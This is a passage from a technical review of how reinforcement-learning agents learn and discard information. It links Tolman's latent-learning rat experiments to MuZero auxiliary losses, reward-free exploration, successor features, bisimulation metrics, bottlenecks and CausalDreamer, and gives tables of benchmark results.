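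Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a similar experiment in 1930, in which rats ran a maze once a day. One group found food every day, one never did, and a third found it for the first time on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure drawn from their data, shows that the third group did as well on day 12 as the group that had always found food. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the days without food but had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

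Reynolds in 1945, and Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949, repeated Blodgett's procedure but didn't find the effect. Croake suggests the food may explain this, because the later experiments used dry pellets, whereas Blodgett used wet mash and his rats were thirsty as well as hungry. Reynolds's rats had also run other mazes before. Croake lists six studies of this type with positive results, including the two originals.

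A more serious objection is that the unfed rats may have had a reward. MacCorquodale and Meehl built a copy of Blodgett's maze in 1951 and let hungry rats explore it without food or water. The rats still tended to avoid the blind alleys, and the researchers concluded that getting out of a blind alley is itself rewarding. Being lifted out of the maze may also be rewarding, so a rat that is always lifted from the end box may learn the way there. If either explanation is right, the rats learned the route because they needed it to get a reward, and the experiments provide no evidence about learning without reward.

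Buxton tried to rule out the second explanation in 1940 by putting rats into the maze and removing them at varying points. After the rats had explored for three nights, he let each hungry rat eat briefly in the food box and then placed it at the start. The rats that had explored were better at finding their way back to the food. Croake concludes that latent learning is real when experiments control for hidden rewards. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, is more sceptical. He reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted it as an error to state that the experiments proved unequivocally that reinforcement was unnecessary.

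An experiment by Spence and Lippitt in 1940 was closer to the case where the reward moves from A to B. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a Y-shaped maze with food at one end and water at the other. The researchers then made each rat hungry or thirsty, choosing the need that its less preferred side would satisfy. The rats went to the correct side more often than expected by chance. The next day the researchers switched the needs, and the rats failed to switch sides. They may have forgotten where the other reward was, or they may have known and followed the previous day's habit. An artificial agent with a complete representation can fail in the second way if it keeps its old policy head.

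These experiments all kept the maze the same. Tolman's best-known test of a changed layout offered rats a shortcut in a new maze, but its result has been replicated less reliably. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reports that only a few of 46 replication attempts reproduced the main effect.

### Why latent knowledge is hard to measure

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) uses Tolman's account of the rats to explain a difficulty in evaluating artificial agents that keep learning throughout one long deployment, in which new goals can arise without warning. Such an agent should pick up knowledge before any reward depends on it, because the experience needed to learn it may not be available later.

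However, this knowledge doesn't show in the agent's behaviour until a reward makes it useful. Before the food appeared, a rat that knew the maze could make as many errors as one that didn't. Afterwards, the knowledge shows only in how quickly the agent adapts, but an agent may also adapt quickly because it learns fast from the new reward. Meinert and colleagues therefore call for a control agent that differs from the tested agent only in the relevant earlier experience.

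Haney used a control of this kind in 1931. His experimental rats explored a maze for 72 hours over four nights, while the control rats spent those nights in a rectangular corridor without blind alleys. Both groups then ran the maze for food once a day for 18 days. The explorers made half as many errors as the controls at first and continued to make fewer. Karn and Porter (1946) also gave separate groups the handling and confinement without the exploration. Their results went in the expected direction but weren't statistically significant.

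In the three-bit world, a good control would be a second agent trained on the reward for A for just as long, but with the part of the screen that shows B left blank. Both agents would see B once the reward moved to it. If the agent with earlier experience of B learned faster, that experience must have helped. Researchers more often compare a pretrained agent with a new network, which is a less precise control. The pretrained agent may learn faster because it already knows what its actions do, or slower because it has lost plasticity.

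Meinert and colleagues also warn that a representation trained on both prediction and reward gives only partial evidence, because the reward may have determined what the representation contains. They call a signal reward-independent if it doesn't depend on the particular reward that later makes the knowledge useful. An agent that learns about B while earning a reward for A would qualify, but it would not provide the same evidence if its designer had added a head for B because a later test would need it.

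### MuZero and three added losses

The most thorough comparison of new layouts and new rewards comes from Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They started with MuZero, the value-equivalent agent, which works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the last 15 images into a representation.
2. A dynamics network takes the representation and an action and computes the next representation. During training it repeats this for five steps without receiving further images.
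3. At each step, three heads predict the reward, the value and the policy.
4. To choose an action, MuZero runs a tree search. It simulates 50 possible continuations with the dynamics network, tries the promising actions more often, and obtains a better policy than the policy head gave it.
5. Training compares the predictions with what happened. The reward target is the real reward, the value target is the sum of the next five discounted rewards plus an estimate of the rest, and the policy target is the improved policy from the search.

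At each moment of play, the loss is

Σ_{k=0}^{5} [CE(π̂ₖ, πₖ) + CE(v̂ₖ, vₖ) + CE(r̂ₖ, rₖ)],

where π is the policy, v the value and r the reward, k counts the simulated steps, hats mark predictions, and CE is cross-entropy. All three terms ultimately depend on reward.

Anand and colleagues then added one of three losses. The reconstruction loss is the average squared error over all pixels plus the error of the worst pixel, so that missing a small object still produces a large loss. In a 96 × 96 image, leaving out a one-pixel ball that differs from the background by 1 in every colour channel adds only 1/9,216 to the average but 1 to the worst-pixel term. The contrastive and self-predictive losses both train the dynamics network to predict the codes of future images, and the self-predictive loss does this in the same way as SPR.

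None of these losses used augmented images, so augmentation can't explain the results as it can for CURL. For comparison, the researchers also built a Q-learning agent with the same network design and stored experience as MuZero but no search. One version also learned a five-step model like MuZero's, which shaped the agent's representation but wasn't used to choose actions.

### New levels in Procgen

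Procgen is a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels, with different maps, terrain and backgrounds. The rules stay the same across levels, so walls always block the way and coins always give a reward. Anand and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game on 500 levels at the hard setting, for 30 million frames, and then tested it on new levels. They scaled each game's scores so that a reference minimum became 0 and a reference maximum became 1. The table gives the median run's average over the games, with the lowest and highest runs in the last column. MuZero alone and MuZero with reconstruction had five runs each, and the others had three.

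| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Range on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Q-learning with a model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44–0.47 |
| Q-learning with a model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45–0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.48–0.55 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.75 |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61–0.65 |
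| MuZero with the self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.57–0.64 |

All three additions raised MuZero's score on new levels. The contrastive agent scored as well after 10 million frames as plain MuZero did after 30 million. The best earlier method in the comparison, designed for this kind of generalisation, scored 0.485 after 200 million frames.

Q-learning gained 0.09 from learning a model that predicts values and rewards, even though it didn't plan with that model. So predicting more reward-related quantities also helped, as it did in MuDreamer. Reconstruction then added another 0.09. The ranking of the losses is less certain than it looks from the medians, because one run with reconstruction reached 0.75, higher than any run with the other two losses.

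An added loss can raise the score on new levels either by making the agent better at the game in general or by shrinking the drop in score from training levels to new ones. The results for individual games distinguish the two. Each cell below gives the score on training levels, then the score on new ones.

| Game | MuZero | With reconstruction | With the contrastive loss | With the self-predictive loss |
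|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Plunder | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| Climber | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.76 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.83 |
| Jumper | 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.73 |
| Dodgeball | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.41 |

In Chaser and Plunder, plain MuZero had barely learned the training levels, so most of the gain there comes from better learning. Climber and Jumper are clearer cases of layout generalisation. MuZero did fairly well on the Jumper training levels, but its score dropped by 0.43 on new ones, compared with only 0.11 with the contrastive loss. In Dodgeball, the contrastive and self-predictive losses roughly halved the score on both training and new levels.

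The contrastive and self-predictive losses make a large difference in some games. The first four games in the table account for the whole average gain, and over the other twelve, agents with either loss average about the same as plain MuZero on new levels. Anand and colleagues also compared agents at equal training performance and found that those with an added loss generally did better on new levels, so faster learning doesn't explain the whole gain.

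Anand and colleagues trained a decoder to produce pictures from plain MuZero's representation and compared them with pictures from the agent trained on reconstruction. In Chaser, MuZero's representation gave the character's exact position only for the present moment. With the reconstruction loss, the model could still place the character several steps ahead. The researchers suggest that reward alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the parts of the dynamics that the task requires. The character's position matters for reward in Chaser, so this failure differs from the usual worry that reward-driven compression discards information irrelevant to reward.

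But the clearer pictures didn't always lead to a better score. In Chaser, the median score on new levels was 0.24 with and without reconstruction, while in Climber it rose from 0.42 to 0.76 with reconstruction.

### The number of training levels

Anand and colleagues then varied how many levels the agents could train on. These are the average scores on new levels:

| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With the contrastive loss | With the self-predictive loss |
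|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

When trained on 10 levels, every agent did well on those levels (0.68 to 0.76) but failed almost completely on new ones. Adding a loss can't help an agent identify which features of ten levels will recur elsewhere, and an encoder can achieve a low reconstruction loss on ten levels by memorising them. With 100 levels, the added losses helped a great deal, and two of the three agents that used them came close to plain MuZero's performance with 500.

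With unlimited levels, the agents train on the same range of levels they are tested on, so the additions can't help by improving generalisation to new layouts. They still raised the score by 0.12 to 0.25, so in that condition they must have helped the agents learn the games. Most of these figures, apart from those for 500 levels, come from a single run, so the differences between the three losses may not be reliable.

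Training on more levels therefore helped more than adding any auxiliary loss. Going from 10 to 500 levels raised plain MuZero's score by 0.43, while the best auxiliary loss at 500 levels raised it by 0.14. This fits the three-bit example in which A and B always agree during training, because no auxiliary loss can supply episodes in which they differ.

### New rewards in Meta-World

Anand and colleagues tested changes of reward in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its ML-1 test changes only the position of the goal, and both MuZero and Q-learning succeeded in more than 97% of attempts. In the ML-10 and ML-45 tests, the agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempts tasks with new reward functions. The agents saw only images and their recent rewards, and they trained for 50 million frames. The researchers then measured success on the new tasks immediately (zero-shot)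 and after 10 million more frames of training on those tasks (fine-tuned).

| Agent | ML-10 training tasks | ML-10 new, zero-shot | ML-10 new, fine-tuned | ML-45 training tasks | ML-45 new, zero-shot | ML-45 new, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |
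| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 78.1% | 17.0% | 60.0% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 77.3% |
| MuZero with the self-predictive loss | 82.5% | 17.8% | 51.3% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 77.2% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference to zero-shot success on new tasks. It added 0.8 points on ML-45 and subtracted 1.5 on ML-10. The two losses that had worked best in Procgen lowered zero-shot success in both tests. On ML-10 they also reduced success after fine-tuning from 94.1% to 60.0% and 51.3%.

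These two losses also lowered success on the training tasks, by 15 to 23 points, even though the researchers gave both a tenth of the weight they had in Procgen. The lower zero-shot scores therefore don't show that the losses produce representations that transfer badly. On ML-45, the self-predictive agent's success on new tasks was 29% of its success on the training tasks, compared with 23% for plain MuZero. The self-predictive agent's main problem may have been learning the training tasks.

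Tolman's design requires a measure of how quickly an agent adapts, which final success after fine-tuning doesn't provide. Anand and colleagues therefore added up each agent's failures during fine-tuning and compared pretrained agents with new ones. Pretraining helped both MuZero and Q-learning. Adding reconstruction to pretraining gave no further benefit by this measure, although it raised MuZero's final success on ML-45 from 76.7% to 81.7%.

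### Why the added losses helped less with new rewards

The added losses helped with new levels but did little for new rewards, which is the reverse of what we would expect from the theory. A new Procgen level has the same reward rule, so a representation that keeps only what the reward needs could in principle work on every level. Missing information should cause problems when the reward changes.

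The low zero-shot scores may have little to do with the representation. Even an agent that encodes B has no reason to stop matching A until it discovers that the reward has changed. Anand and colleagues themselves suggest that exploring to find the new reward may be the main obstacle. Even a perfect model of how objects move doesn't specify whether a robot arm should push a block or lift it. They add that a 15-frame history may be too short for the agent to infer the task.

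Results from Wołczyk and colleagues, as described by Meinert and colleagues, support this explanation. At the start of each new task, Wołczyk's group had the agent explore using policies from earlier tasks instead of random actions. This improved transfer on average, though the benefit varied between pairs of tasks. Better exploration can thus speed up learning without changing what the representation keeps.

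Anand and colleagues also suggest that MuZero's training data came mostly from behaviour suited to the training tasks. If a robot arm has only practised pushing, for example, its data may not include what happens when it lifts a block. In that case, an added loss can't help the model learn about lifting, because it can preserve only information that is in the data. They propose a phase of exploration before training on rewards.

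Their remaining explanation is that reward-based training makes the model over-represent features that matter for the training tasks. This explanation is closest to the brittleness argument but has the least support here. If missing features were the main obstacle, reconstruction should have helped, unless the reward terms still dominated the shared encoder.

ML-45 is also a poor test of training on one reward. Its agents learned from 45 reward functions, and an encoder trained on 45 tasks may already keep most of what a further task needs. In Vakalis's experiments, adding independent reward targets brought more variables into the representation, and reconstruction alone was enough when the variables were plainly visible. MuZero's representation in ML-45 may therefore have left out little that another loss could add. The Procgen agents each learned under one reward rule, but they were tested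 under the same rule. Neither half of the study trained an agent on one reward and then switched to another, which is the case the theory describes.

Meta-World's tasks don't differ only in reward either. Opening a drawer and closing a box have different reward functions, but they also involve different objects. A success rate of 17.7% on ML-45 is lower than the 20% an agent would get by mastering one of the five test tasks and failing the rest.

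### Exploring before the reward is known

If biased data were part of the problem, the obvious remedy would be to let the agent explore before it has a task. Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with a world model. As Meinert and colleagues describe it, the agent trains several small networks to predict what will happen one step ahead, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that it has something to learn. It uses its world model to plan how to reach situations where it expects them to disagree strongly. Once it is given a reward function, the agent trains a policy inside the model, with little or no further experience of the real environment.

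Using disagreement instead of prediction error keeps the agent from getting stuck on random noise. In the three-bit world, no predictor can do better than chance on the next value of N, so an agent that seeks out prediction errors would keep returning to N forever. Meinert and colleagues cite the standard example, a television that shows random noise. Networks that have seen enough of N all learn to give each value a probability of one half, so they agree and the agent stops seeking it out.

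Another way to avoid the trap is to measure surprise only in features that help predict the agent's own actions, as Pathak and colleagues' Intrinsic Curiosity Module does. Agents trained with it explored games without any game reward, and the resulting exploration policy then sped up learning on unseen levels. But such features can leave out objects the agent can't influence, such as the falling fruit in Rakelly and colleagues' experiment, and a later reward may depend on those objects.

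Jin and colleagues proved that an agent can explore without a reward and collect enough data to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward specified later. Their proof covers only environments with fixed-length episodes and few enough states to list in a table. Because the table never merges two states, the proof doesn't address what information an encoder keeps.

Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, used tables of this kind in a simulation that shows the separate benefit of having a model. Their agents, some of them alongside an expert, learned for ten episodes in a 10 × 10 grid with four reward sites. The researchers then swapped the values of two sites and ran ten more episodes. In 1,000 simulations, performance fell at first for nearly all agents, but every type that had learned how moves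 lead from one square to another adapted to the new values and recovered. The difference came from whether agents could replan, not from missing information about their position, since all of them could tell every square apart.

### Zero-shot transfer to a new reward

Some methods aim to act well under a new reward without further training. Successor features make this possible when the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features. An agent that has learned the successor features ψ of several policies can calculate w·ψ for each policy and action, where w holds the new reward's weights, and take the action with the highest result. This step, called generalised policy improvement, requires no new experience once w is known, and the resulting policy is at least as good as each of the old ones.

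Meinert and colleagues point out that in Barreto and colleagues' experiments with successor features, the features were either given or learned from earlier tasks with rewards. The experiments therefore don't show that an agent can find suitable features before it needs them. VISR, a later method, learns its features and a set of policies without any task reward, then estimates w from brief exposure to the new task's reward. Its features reflect what the agent can control, so they may have the same drawback as those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. APS combines successor features with an incentive to visit many different states.

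Forward-backward representations don't require anyone to choose features. They start from the fact that, for a fixed policy and a reward that depends on the state,

Q(s,a) = Σ_{s′} M(s,a,s′) r(s′),

where M(s,a,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. M depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so an agent can learn it beforehand. The full table would be enormous, so the method approximates each entry as the product of two short lists of numbers, f(s,a)·b(s′). Leaving out a weighting for how often each state appears in the data, this gives

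Q(s,a) ≈ f(s,a)·z, with z = Σ_{s′} b(s′) r(s′).

The agent trains a policy in advance for each possible z. When it is given a reward, it estimates z from a few states with known rewards and follows the matching policy.

The agent's only record of the new reward is the list z, which can be too short. Suppose an environment has four rooms and z has two numbers. If b is (1, 0) for rooms 1 and 2 and (0, 1) for rooms 3 and 4, then a reward in room 1 and a reward in room 2 both give z = (1, 0). The agent behaves the same way in both cases, even if its encoder distinguishes the rooms perfectly. A different b would change which rewards share a z, but two numbers can't separate every possible reward over four rooms. Meinert and colleagues therefore say that the method promises near-optimal policies for arbitrary rewards only within the limits of this approximation.

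DreamZero, a recent robot model that predicts video and actions together, made some progress on tasks absent from its robot training data. Meinert and colleagues count this as evidence that prediction without task reward can support transfer. However, DreamZero learned from a fixed dataset, so it didn't have to preserve what it knew while learning something else.

Most experiments in this field divide training into a phase without the later reward and a phase with it. The switch between phases signals when the agent should stop exploring and start pursuing the reward, but a long deployment would have no such signal. Continual-Dreamer comes closer to that situation because it combines exploration like Plan2Explore's with task rewards as it moves through a series of tasks. But the exploration and task rewards are both active throughout, so its results can't show whether knowledge acquired without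 reward made the later tasks easier. To find out, researchers would have to give a second agent the same tasks and rewards but withhold the reward-free experience, as Haney did when he kept his control rats out of the maze.

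## Experiments in which discarding information helps

In most of the tests so far, keeping extra information did little harm because the screens showed little that was irrelevant. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues point out in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) that in standard robot simulations and Atari games, almost anything that changes on screen is likely to matter for the task. A camera on a real car, by contrast, records mostly clouds, buildings and shadows. An encoder that stores all of this has less capacity to represent the road, and a head trained on its output may rely on scenery that looks different the next day.

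### Large backgrounds and small objects

A reconstruction loss adds up errors over pixels, so an object's weight in the loss depends on its area and contrast rather than its importance to the task. Suppose a 64 × 64 image (4,096 pixels) contains a ball two pixels wide and two high, which differs from the background by 1 unit of brightness. A decoder without information about the ball's position will leave the ball out, giving a squared error of about 4. If the other 4,092 pixels brighten and dim together, as under passing clouds, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a decoder that leaves out this variation has an average squared error of 4,092 × 0.1² ≈ 41.

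One number in the code is enough to describe the clouds and remove their error of 41, while removing the ball's error of 4 takes two numbers, the ball's coordinates. A small code should therefore store the clouds. The ball accounts for the larger error only when the background's standard deviation falls below about 0.03.

The result depends on how the background varies. If each pixel flickered independently, the background error would still total 41, but each extra number in the code could remove only 0.01 of it, so storing the ball would be better. Backgrounds with large-scale structure, such as videos, compete with the ball for space in the code much more strongly than random speckle does.

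In the small-object tests by Morihira and colleagues, one ball has a twelfth of its normal width, so it covers about 1/144 of its normal area and loses most of its weight in a reconstruction loss, although catching it earns the same reward. The researchers also hid parts of the image to see which ones affected each agent's policy. When an arm had to reach a tiny target, R2-Dreamer's policy depended sharply on the target, while the other agents' policies depended on more diffuse areas. The researchers left moving backgrounds to future work.

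Decoder-free versions of Dreamer try to address this problem, and Huang's proof that latent prediction need not encode a nuisance is an argument for them. Zhang and colleagues instead used the reward to decide what the representation should keep.

### A distance between states

Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), builds on model irrelevance, the strictest of Li and colleagues' rules for merging states. That rule separates two states whose rewards differ by even a tiny amount. A bisimulation metric softens it into a distance:

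d(s₁,s₂) = max_a [(1 − c)|R(s₁,a) − R(s₂,a)| + c W(P(·|s₁,a), P(·|s₂,a); d)].

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition is recursive because d is also used to measure the distances between next states. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are close to each other.

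In the three-bit world with a reward for matching A, two frames with the same A give the same reward for each action, now and later, so d = 0 whatever B and N are. If A differs, the rewards differ by 1 at every step, so d = (1 − c) + cd, which gives d = 1. A code that reproduces these distances must keep A but can drop B and N.

Finding the maximum over actions is impractical for a robot with continuous controls, so DBC uses an on-policy version, which compares only what happens under the agent's current policy. Training repeats these steps:

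1. The agent acts and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. It draws a batch of stored experiences and pairs each one with another from a shuffled copy of the batch.
3. The encoder computes codes z₁ and z₂ for each pair, and a dynamics model predicts a distribution over each next code.
4. The encoder changes to reduce

(‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γW₂(P̂(·|z₁,a₁), P̂(·|z₂,a₂)))²,

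where ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes, and W₂ is a form of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for Gaussian distributions. The agent also trains its policy, its value heads and the dynamics model, and the errors of the value heads and the dynamics model shape the encoder too.

Suppose two codes are 3 apart and their rewards are 1 and 0. Suppose also that the predicted next codes have equal spread and centres 2 apart, and that γ is 0.9. The target distance is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the update moves the codes slightly closer together.

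### Moving backgrounds and a simulated motorway

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine simulated robot tasks with image inputs. The backgrounds were plain, drifting coloured circles, or natural videos. The comparison agents included SLAC, which learns a dynamics model with a reconstruction loss, and two copies of DBC's architecture, one with a reconstruction loss and one with a contrastive loss in place of the bisimulation loss.

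SLAC generally did best with plain backgrounds. With circles in the background, DBC held steady while the other methods began to decline, and with natural videos DBC did substantially better than all of them. The two copies differ from DBC mainly in the loss, which makes this more convincing than a comparison between unrelated agents. An agent trained with circles also learned to ignore backgrounds well enough to work with videos it had never encountered.

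A driving test used more realistic images. The agent had 1,000 steps to travel as far as it could along a simulated motorway with 20 other vehicles. Its five roof cameras together covered 300 degrees. It was rewarded for progress along the road and penalised for collisions and steering. The table gives averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps. SAC learns from reward alone, and DeepMDP adds losses for predicting the reward and the next code.

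| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (metres) | 123.2 | 106.7 | 179.0 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC's final performance was 46.8% better than the next best method's, but this was with only three seeds, and its crashes were harder than DeepMDP's. The versions with reconstruction and contrastive losses did poorly, and on these images adding a reconstruction loss was worse than adding no loss. SAC had no loss that trained it to discard information, yet the researchers judged that it did surprisingly well.

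### How much the distance loss contributes

These results don't show that the bisimulation distance caused the improvement, because DBC also contains a self-predictive loss. DBC trains its dynamics model to predict the next code, and the prediction error also updates the encoder.

In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five behavioral metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP to separate the effects of the methods' components. They used 20 tasks with numerical inputs and 14 with images, and varied the noise to make 370 configurations. They measured returns and how well each encoder filtered out distractions. In one setting, they trained the encoder with only the distance loss.

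SAC and DeepMDP were strong baselines. One bisimulation-type method, SimSR, did best on the numerical tasks, mostly because of its self-predictive loss and its normalisation of the code. Training the encoder with the distance loss alone improved filtering only marginally. Luo and colleagues also found that greyscale videos, the distraction in most earlier studies, added little difficulty, while random noise on every pixel remained hard. Their study weakens the case for a loss that actively merges states, but not the case against reconstruction on cluttered images. Most of the benefit seems to come from predicting rewards and future codes, without predicting pixels.

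They divide the hidden state into a task-relevant part and a noise part, which evolves independently of everything else and doesn't affect the reward. When the reward is for A, both B and N meet this definition of noise. An encoder that filters perfectly must then merge frames that differ only in B, so a high filtering score on such benchmarks doesn't show whether the encoder removed a nuisance or something a later reward will need.

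### Rare rewards, constant rewards and new rewards

DBC can also merge states that the current task needs to distinguish. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, trace this to uninformative rewards. If an agent in a large maze has never found the reward, |r₁ − r₂| is zero for every pair of states, and the target distance is γ times the distance between the next codes. If the largest distance starts at 1 and the encoder matches its targets exactly, the largest distance after n rounds is at most γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, it falls below 0.01 within 50 rounds. All the codes are then nearly identical before the agent has learned the value of any state.

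Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also show that codes can grow without limit, so they cap the size of the code. They then reward the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly and add a loss for identifying the agent's actions. They report that the agent copes better with distractions and rare rewards. The added loss doesn't depend on reward, but the code may still leave out objects like the falling fruit in Rakelly and colleagues' experiment.

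*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proposes another repair, replacing the difference between observed rewards with the difference between predicted rewards. It proves that the distances don't all collapse to zero, assuming the reward predictor's errors have some variance. But a distance that comes from prediction error needn't reflect anything useful.

Rewards can also become uninformative when an agent succeeds. An agent that always matches A earns a reward of 1 in every frame. The on-policy distance between any two frames is then 0, even when A differs and the agent has to act differently. Training on that distance alone would push the encoder to erase the one bit the policy uses. This is another form of the gap that Hyeon and colleagues found between predicting values and choosing actions. DBC is partly protected because its encoder also learns from action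 values.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the code keeps all causal ancestors of the training reward, which are the variables that affect it directly or through other variables. The code should therefore support a new reward that depends on a subset of those variables. To test this, they froze an encoder trained on a walking task and trained new agents on its code to stand and to run. They report that the code was sufficient for both. But they also say that a representation learned for walking won't generalise to picking up objects, because the encoder will have ignored the objects. Changing the reward from A to B is like changing the task from walking to picking up objects.

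*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise describes bisimulation as well suited to one known reward and less suitable for pretraining when the later task may change. According to the paper, DBC's predictive model can make the code capture noise that is correlated over time. The predictive model might in practice also make the code keep some of B, since B persists over time too, although DBC's distance loss does not encourage this.

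### Agents with an explicit bottleneck

Igl and colleagues penalised information directly in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019). Their encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and a penalty keeps that distribution close to a fixed reference, which limits how much information each code carries about the current observation. Because sampling noisy codes also makes the agent act erratically and learn from worse data, they suppressed the noise while the agent gathered experience. The combination improved generalisation to new layouts in CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels.

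Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine compressed whole sequences of observations in *Robust Predictable Control* (2021). Their agent pays only for information in the new code that its previous code and action didn't predict, so the penalty at each step resembles the KL loss in Dreamer:

KL[q(z_t|x_t) ‖ p(z_t|z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})].

In Dreamer, this term trains only the world model. Here it is also a penalty in the agent's reward, so the policy learns to prefer situations it can predict. A driver under the same penalty would choose a wide, empty road over a narrow, busy one. The resulting agents were more robust when observations were missing, because they could continue for a while on predicted codes. But an agent trained on the reward for A would be penalized for storing B and gain no reward from it, so it should drop B.

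A simpler bottleneck restricts the number of dimensions instead of the number of bits. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, placed a fixed projection between the encoder and the heads. If the encoder outputs a list z of D numbers, the heads receive only

h = Bᵀz,

a list of k numbers, where B is a random matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. B never changes during training. The researchers compared agents with and without the projection, using ten seeds for each setting.

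On simple control tasks such as swinging up a jointed pendulum, projecting the encoder's output to two numbers was enough to match the ordinary agents, but projecting it to one was not. On MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, one to three numbers were enough. Full Atari games and larger simulated robots needed more, but always far fewer than the 256 or 512 numbers the encoder produced. On ten Meta-World tasks that one agent learned together, a projection to 24 numbers modestly improved performance. Adjusting the projection during training was less reliable than keeping it fixed, and in the Atari game Phoenix it could make performance collapse.

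Todorov and Sabatelli also prove that if the optimal values are a linear function of the encoder's features, the projection does not reduce what the network can express as long as k is at least the rank of that function. The rank can't exceed the number of outputs, so it is at most 3 for a network that outputs values for three actions. This makes small thresholds in simple games less surprising.

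The experiments show how few numbers a task's heads need, but not that the agents discarded everything else. Even Sevetlidis's one-number code kept some information that its task didn't use. Todorov and Sabatelli tested each agent only on its training tasks, so their results don't show whether a two-number code would support a different reward.

### Sorting information instead of deleting it

An agent could avoid distraction without losing B if it kept irrelevant information apart from the information that its heads use. Several methods sort what they observe by whether the agent can influence it and whether it affects the reward. For a robot that earns a reward for carrying a parcel through an open door, the four types might be:

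| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can influence it | the parcel's position | the robot's shadow |
| The robot can't influence it | which door is open | clouds outside the window |

Wang and colleagues introduced this division in 2022 with their method, Denoised MDPs. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method keeps only the type in the top left of the table. This is safe if the uncontrollable part only adds to or subtracts from the reward, as good weather might, because the best action stays the same. It isn't safe for the open door, which determines where the robot should go. *CausalDreamer* cites theory from a later method, IFactor, showing that an agent needs all the reward-relevant variables to learn a policy, including those it can't control.

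CausalDreamer keeps all four types. It starts from a pretrained world model with 350 million parameters, in which a frozen image compressor turns each frame into a code V. Four small networks convert V into four groups of numbers. Only the two "controllable" groups receive the agent's last action, and a reward predictor reads only the two "reward-relevant" groups. The training loss is

‖Q(z) − V‖² + λ × (error in predicting the reward),

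where z contains all four groups and Q is a network that rebuilds V from them. The first term discourages the groups from losing anything between them, and the second pushes information about the reward into the two groups that must predict it. The researchers then fine-tuned the dynamics model to predict z.

To test the separation, they rendered the same simulated episodes with two different backgrounds, keeping the robot's movements and rewards identical, and measured which parts of the representation changed. The reward-irrelevant groups accounted for 79% of the change when the task was catching a ball in a cup, and 74% when it was turning an object with a robot finger. In the original code V, the corresponding parts accounted for 44% and 46%, close to an even split. The separation is clear but incomplete, since about a quarter of the change still occurred in groups that should not have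 changed.

Jha and colleagues scaled planning scores so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches an expert. On ten training tasks, CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 and the pretrained model averaged 0.175. The table shows their scores when one aspect of a training task changed.

| What changed | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| background (ball in cup) | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| background (finger) | 0.087 | 0.316 |
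| object to push (a banana instead of a cube) | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| maze layout, first maze | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| maze layout, second maze | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| maze layout, third maze | 0.647 | 0.527 |

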